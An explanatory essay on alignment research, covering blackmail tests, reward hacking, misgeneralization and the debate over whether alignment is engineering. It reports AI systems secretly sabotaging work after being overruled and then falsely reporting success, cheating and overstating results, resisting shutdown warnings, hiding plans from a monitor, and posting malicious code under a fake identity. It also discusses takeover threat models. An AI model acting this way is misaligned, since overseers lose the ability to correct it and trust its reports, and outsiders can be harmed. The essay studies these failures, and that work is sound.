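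In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers knew that reward hacking on programming tasks had caused a model's misalignment. Standard safety training left up to 70% of the misalignment in place, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists more diverse safety training among the remedies that worked. So the pattern in Claude, where narrow safety training failed and broader training succeeded, can also arise when the misalignment comes from training other than safety training. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the programming tasks and one without, would be a better test.

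### Good actions and good reasons

The obvious way to fill a gap in safety training is to add correct examples. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate scenarios similar to tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In each scenario, an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and they kept about 10,000 in which the AI declined to do so. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these and several other datasets. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests.

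| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions and good reasons in test-like scenarios | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with good actions and good reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To obtain good reasons, the researchers told Claude to reflect on its ethical obligations while generating responses, then removed this instruction before training. Azarbal and colleagues had done the same with an instruction to pass the tests. In both cases, the selected examples ended in an acceptable action, but the removed instruction had shaped the reasoning, and training shifted the model toward that instruction.

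In one response generated without the extra instruction, an AI that inspects ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but only after a long account of the disasters that would follow if the rival replaced it. The action is good but the reasoning is doubtful, so a model that learns from this example is trained to build a case for sabotage as well as to refuse.

Comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per dataset gave similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% did not come from having more examples. The effect of the reasons alone is less certain, because the responses may also have differed in length or tone.

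In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in charge.

Training on advice about dilemmas did little unless the advice was good. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no added data.

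### Why success on the test did not transfer

After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. These models differ in many other ways, so a comparison between versions of Sonnet 4 is more informative. On a broader automated assessment, the version trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, better than the versions trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

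A likely reason is that the scenarios were too similar. Each gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it. A model could do well by learning "refuse when a shortcut like this appears". That rule fits the examples just as well as "don't harm people to reach a goal" but is less useful elsewhere. The CoinRun agent had the same problem, and training it on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have helped. Varied advice makes such a narrow rule harder to learn because the user's problem keeps changing and the answer explains which considerations matter.

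Training on the test also makes the test less useful as a warning. A near-zero blackmail rate was once evidence that a model was generally well behaved, but after this training it may only mean that the model has learned to handle blackmail scenarios. Anthropic has since described AI agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts in simulated workplaces. After an incident involving a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training for the model's biased reasoning. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

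What models learn from documents and stories may not transfer reliably either. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on a large collection of documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs with one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs and one trained on neither. After further training in reasoning, the first two did about equally well on most conversation tests, and no worse than the third. The first model did clearly better on blackmail, but all three did about equally well on average in tests with tools.

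A model can also adopt the view presented in documents without generalizing from it as its developers intend. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view in debates, but when it learned to hack during reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Adding a short statement to the training prompt that hacking was acceptable prevented the problem.

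Some training does generalize more widely. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that including a small share of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour well beyond the examples it had trained on.

### A coverage gap or a wrong rule

Kutasov and colleagues diagnose something close to a coverage gap, but their results suggest that missing situations were only part of the problem. Training on 10,000 correct examples of those situations reduced misbehaviour by only a third, while a much smaller dataset about other situations nearly eliminated it. If the missing situations were the whole problem, the 10,000 examples should have come close to solving it.

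Misgeneralization fits these results better. If safety training taught "Claude behaves well in conversations" when Anthropic meant "behave well", then giving the AI another name or a set of tools would reveal the difference. But misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation. Both diagnoses may apply: safety training may have lacked the relevant situations, and in them Claude may have followed a rule it learned in pretraining.

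In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how to study the two problems separately. They trained models on documents about a fictional shipping office whose charter sets out which crew should get each job. The charter never mentions cost, so the crew it prescribes may not be the cheapest.

To study wrong rules, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

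When fine-tuned on correct decisions that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model learned those five fully but followed the other two just 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Every label was correct, so the remaining failures came from the examples' incomplete coverage. The evidence is limited because most conditions had only one training run, and the task, choosing crews, is much simpler than an ethical dilemma.

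A similar design could clarify the blackmail case. Investigators could present the same dilemma with and without tools, under different names, and with and without a goal that blackmail would serve. If adding tools alone caused the misbehaviour, that would point to missing tool-use examples. If the model also recommended blackmail in ordinary conversations whenever it served the goal, more tool-use examples would probably not fix the problem.

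## When is an alignment problem just engineering?

The blackmail case could support either side of the dispute over whether alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is just engineering. Anthropic tried one dataset after another until the blackmail nearly stopped, which is how engineers solve many problems. But one dataset that stopped it in the test had much less effect elsewhere, and a less careful team might have declared success after that test.

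"Just engineering" is too vague to test as it stands. It becomes testable if it means that a failure meets five conditions:

1. Developers can observe the failure often enough to measure it.
2. People can tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour.
3. Developers can try a repair quickly and cheaply.
4. The repair also works in situations unlike the ones they used to develop it.
5. People can recover from any harm the model does in the meantime.

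ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins comes close to meeting all five conditions. Anyone can count how often the word appears and see that it doesn't belong, and an out-of-place mention does little harm.

People can lose the ability to judge behaviour even in simple tasks. Ngo and colleagues describe a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. More feedback based on the same camera would have reinforced this behaviour. A second camera would probably have exposed it, so engineers can sometimes restore people's ability to judge what a system is doing.

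Rare failures are hard to observe. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, developers need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking whether a fix has halved the rate takes many more.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A developer who mistakes misgeneralization for label noise will look for wrong labels, correct them and retest the model on similar cases. This would not have helped in CoinRun, because every label was right. In a language model, relabelling may fix the cases developers measure but leave the wrong rule in place everywhere else.

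Tools for cleaning training data can also have the same flaw as the model being trained. In their work on blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues selected training responses with a preference model, a model that predicts which responses people would favour. This worked even worse than keeping every response in which the AI didn't misbehave. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor understanding of how to behave in such situations.

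Mistaking ambiguity or noise for a wrong goal raises a false alarm. Someone who saw Gemini 2.5 Pro ignore a shutdown warning and concluded that it wanted to survive might hold back a useful model or train it against a motive it doesn't have. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to believe a real alarm.

Some failures are harder to dismiss as engineering problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory where a project leader had overruled its objections to an experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly altered the work. In one, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the job had run normally. Misunderstood instructions can't explain that. The model may have suspected a test, but it sabotaged the work about as often when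 it didn't raise that possibility (4 of 8 runs) as when it did (7 of 12). The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so the rate doesn't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use.

People underrate a model when they mistake an unused ability for a missing one. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 assessment by its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, gives an example. An AI had built a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but the questions included an intermediate answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. Someone who asked only the first question might have concluded that the AI couldn't find such flaws, and chosen safeguards too weak for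 its real ability.

The second question does hint that something is wrong. Greenblatt also describes an AI that, given a similar request, kept asking where the problem was when there was none. A fair test would ask the AI the same question about both sound and flawed datasets.

The same mistake can happen with ethical judgement. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In another run of the same scenario, it refused to send the investors a notice because the figure in it was misleadingly low. The model could therefore recognize the problem at least sometimes, so training it to spot fraud might not be the remedy it most needs.

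### When more ability makes a failure worse

A developer might instead mistake a wrong goal for a missing ability and try to cure it by making the model more capable. The planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe shows why this can backfire. It relies on two learned models:

- a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state of the world, sₜ, from the previous state and the agent's action
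- a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts how much reward that state will bring

The agent predicts where each plan would lead and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. A better transition model does not correct a biased reward model.

Consider an invented customer-service agent that learned its reward model from customers' ratings.

| Plan | Real value to the customer | Predicted rating |
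|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 10 | 6 |
| Persuade the customer that the fault is gone | −10 | 8 |
| Delete the account by accident | −40 | 0 |

Suppose only the top two plans are available. An agent that can't predict consequences picks at random, for an average value of 0. One that predicts them perfectly always chooses persuasion, for a value of −10, so better prediction makes the outcome worse. If all three plans are available, the random agent averages about −13 and the perfect planner still gets −10, so better prediction helps a little. With a correct reward model, the perfect planner would get 10 in both cases.

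Whether more ability improves the results of an agent with a wrong goal therefore depends on whether its blunders are worse than the plan that goal favours. Ability can also add new plans. If the agent becomes skilled enough to falsify its ratings, and doing so has a predicted rating of 10 but a value of −60 to the customer, an agent that plans perfectly will choose to falsify them and the customer will get −60. Ngo and colleagues' argument holds as a warning about what could happen, but it doesn't imply that every gain in ability is harmful.

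Evidence from real models is mixed. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, but cheated much more. This fits the argument's prediction of fewer failures of competence and more skilful pursuit of the wrong thing. However, he began giving the AI harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out, and he attributes most of the improvement to its ability to handle a million tokens at once instead of 200,000.

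Anthropic's own assessments suggest the opposite. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that in automated audits Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 better still, even as the models became more capable. But Anthropic had also improved the models' safety training over that period. A cleaner test of capability's effect would take one trained model, vary only its tools or the time it has to plan, and score it on both the intended goal and the suspected proxy.

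### The case for engineering

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more worried in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were rigging tests and lying. He wrote an internal memo about it that, by his own account, did not age well. Simple measures worked. To stop behaviour such as blackmail, his colleagues made some example responses, reinforcement learning tasks and data for training reward models, and the measured rate was close to zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

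Opus 4.5 is better evidence for this than Sonnet 4.5, because Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios much like the test. Leike also addresses the worry that models behave well only when they notice they are being tested. His colleagues found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested. The final model suspected this less often and behaved better.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that AI developers are already succeeding at making models that intend to do what people want. He left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress is too smooth for any one new model to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the disagreement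 is about whether people will remain able to recover from their mistakes.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides strong experimental support for the engineering view. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods. Each method had to finish training in about half an hour on one processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers.

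Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing a single test. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

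For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also reduced almost all of the failures in simulated conversations, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, which fits Anthropic's experience with blackmail.

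The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake them. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal but couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the best methods reduced the gap by 23% and 29%, so most of it remained.

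In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early model to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so 65% may overstate how well the early model would behave elsewhere.

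Chen and colleagues chose failures that were easy to observe, grade and test. Their study is therefore good evidence that repairs can transfer when a failure meets those conditions, but not that most failures meet them. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. If each of 150 attempts took three days to evaluate, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days instead of two.

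The agents making the repairs also needed monitoring, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in 8 an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The case that the hard part is still to come

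Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo moon programme, to a famously hard problem in mathematics. If alignment only requires removing misbehaviour that people can easily detect, he puts it at the steam-engine end and expects developers to succeed, but he doubts that this is all it requires.

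People can still read what current models do, and misaligned models often write down their bad reasons. Hubinger is most worried about training for long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards agents for gathering money and influence, and an agent with its own goals might learn to behave well in training to keep those goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He isn't reassured that the problem hasn't appeared yet, because developers have done little training of this kind.

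An alignment problem can go unsolved even if it is just engineering. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that people would probably still die at that level of difficulty, and rejects Hubinger's confidence that developers can meet the challenge. Leike makes a milder version of this point, warning that someone still has to solve the solvable problems.

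*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the plan to have AI do alignment research. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about a new model's safety. Training an AI on human approval will remove the errors reviewers notice but leave the ones they miss. The remaining errors could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

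Combining evidence is also difficult because tests can share blind spots. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they always fail together, all three miss it 20% of the time, and reviewers who assume independence will underestimate the risk by a factor of 25. Shared blind spots are especially likely in research by many copies of one AI.

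Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' figures on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers can count these failures only because they know that no honest solution exists, and they have no such check for an open research question.

Greenblatt's experience suggests this is already a practical problem. On large or hard-to-check tasks, he found that Claude models often left work unfinished, overstated what they had achieved and cheated without making it clear. The first AI's report often misled a second AI that reviewed the work. He suspects that training rewarded work that looked successful, though he often couldn't tell misalignment from a lack of ability. This is mainly one expert's experience with two models that newer ones have since replaced, on tasks chosen to push them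 to their limits.

His forecasts don't fully support either side. He gave about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% that they would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, is more pessimistic about the near future. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (reported in Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

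His example came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a second identity to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable. This is strong evidence that a model can pursue a score by means nobody intended. It also shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone corrects it. However, people did discover this behaviour and could easily judge it wrong, so it isn't evidence that they have lost the ability to correct it.

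In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano accepted part of the engineering view. He expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control. Several approaches together might have better odds, unless they all fail for the same reason.

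Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the bleakest position. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated the question with Geoffrey Irving in August 2026. In *Transcript*, gustaf's (2026) written record of the debate, Irving strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions. Irving is also one of Bowkis's co-authors, so a person can take undetected errors seriously and still think that people can solve the problem.

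### Data as the cure and data as the cause

Fixing a failure with more or different data doesn't show that bad data caused it. Chen and colleagues' agents repaired failures without establishing what had caused them, and 74% of the agents' methods trained a model partly on its own outputs. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced a failure that wrong labels had not caused. In OLMo 2, swapping the labels on suspect pairs greatly reduced harmful answers, but this was only weak evidence that the original labels were wrong.

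Bad data can also cause a failure that more data won't fix. The system with the claw learned from wrong labels, and the people who supplied them would have kept making the same mistake. Correcting wrong labels requires someone who knows the right answer, so systematic label error, which sounds like the most ordinary cause, could become the hardest to remove if models begin to produce work that nobody can grade.

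Neither claim therefore settles whether a repair will hold for more capable models. Leike concedes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can understand what models produce. Once they no longer can, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that developers can't see and don't fully trust. He thinks people need to build a trustworthy AI that is as good at alignment research as they are, while they can still read and understand its work. They then wouldn't have to align a superintelligence themselves.

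The main disagreement is whether people can grade alignment research well enough for this plan. Leike points out that many parts of alignment research can already be measured, and suggests that AI researchers could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that repetition doesn't remove an error that every attempt shares, and that no measure exists for the final judgement that a model is safe.

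Researchers can test part of this now. Hubinger recommends building models with deliberate faults, so that researchers know what is wrong. One team could plant a fault, and a second could try to repair the model using only graders who can't see it. The first team would then check whether the fault was gone. Repeating the test with increasingly capable models and the same graders would show whether repairs start to fail as the gap between models and graders widens, at least for the kinds of fault people know how to plant.
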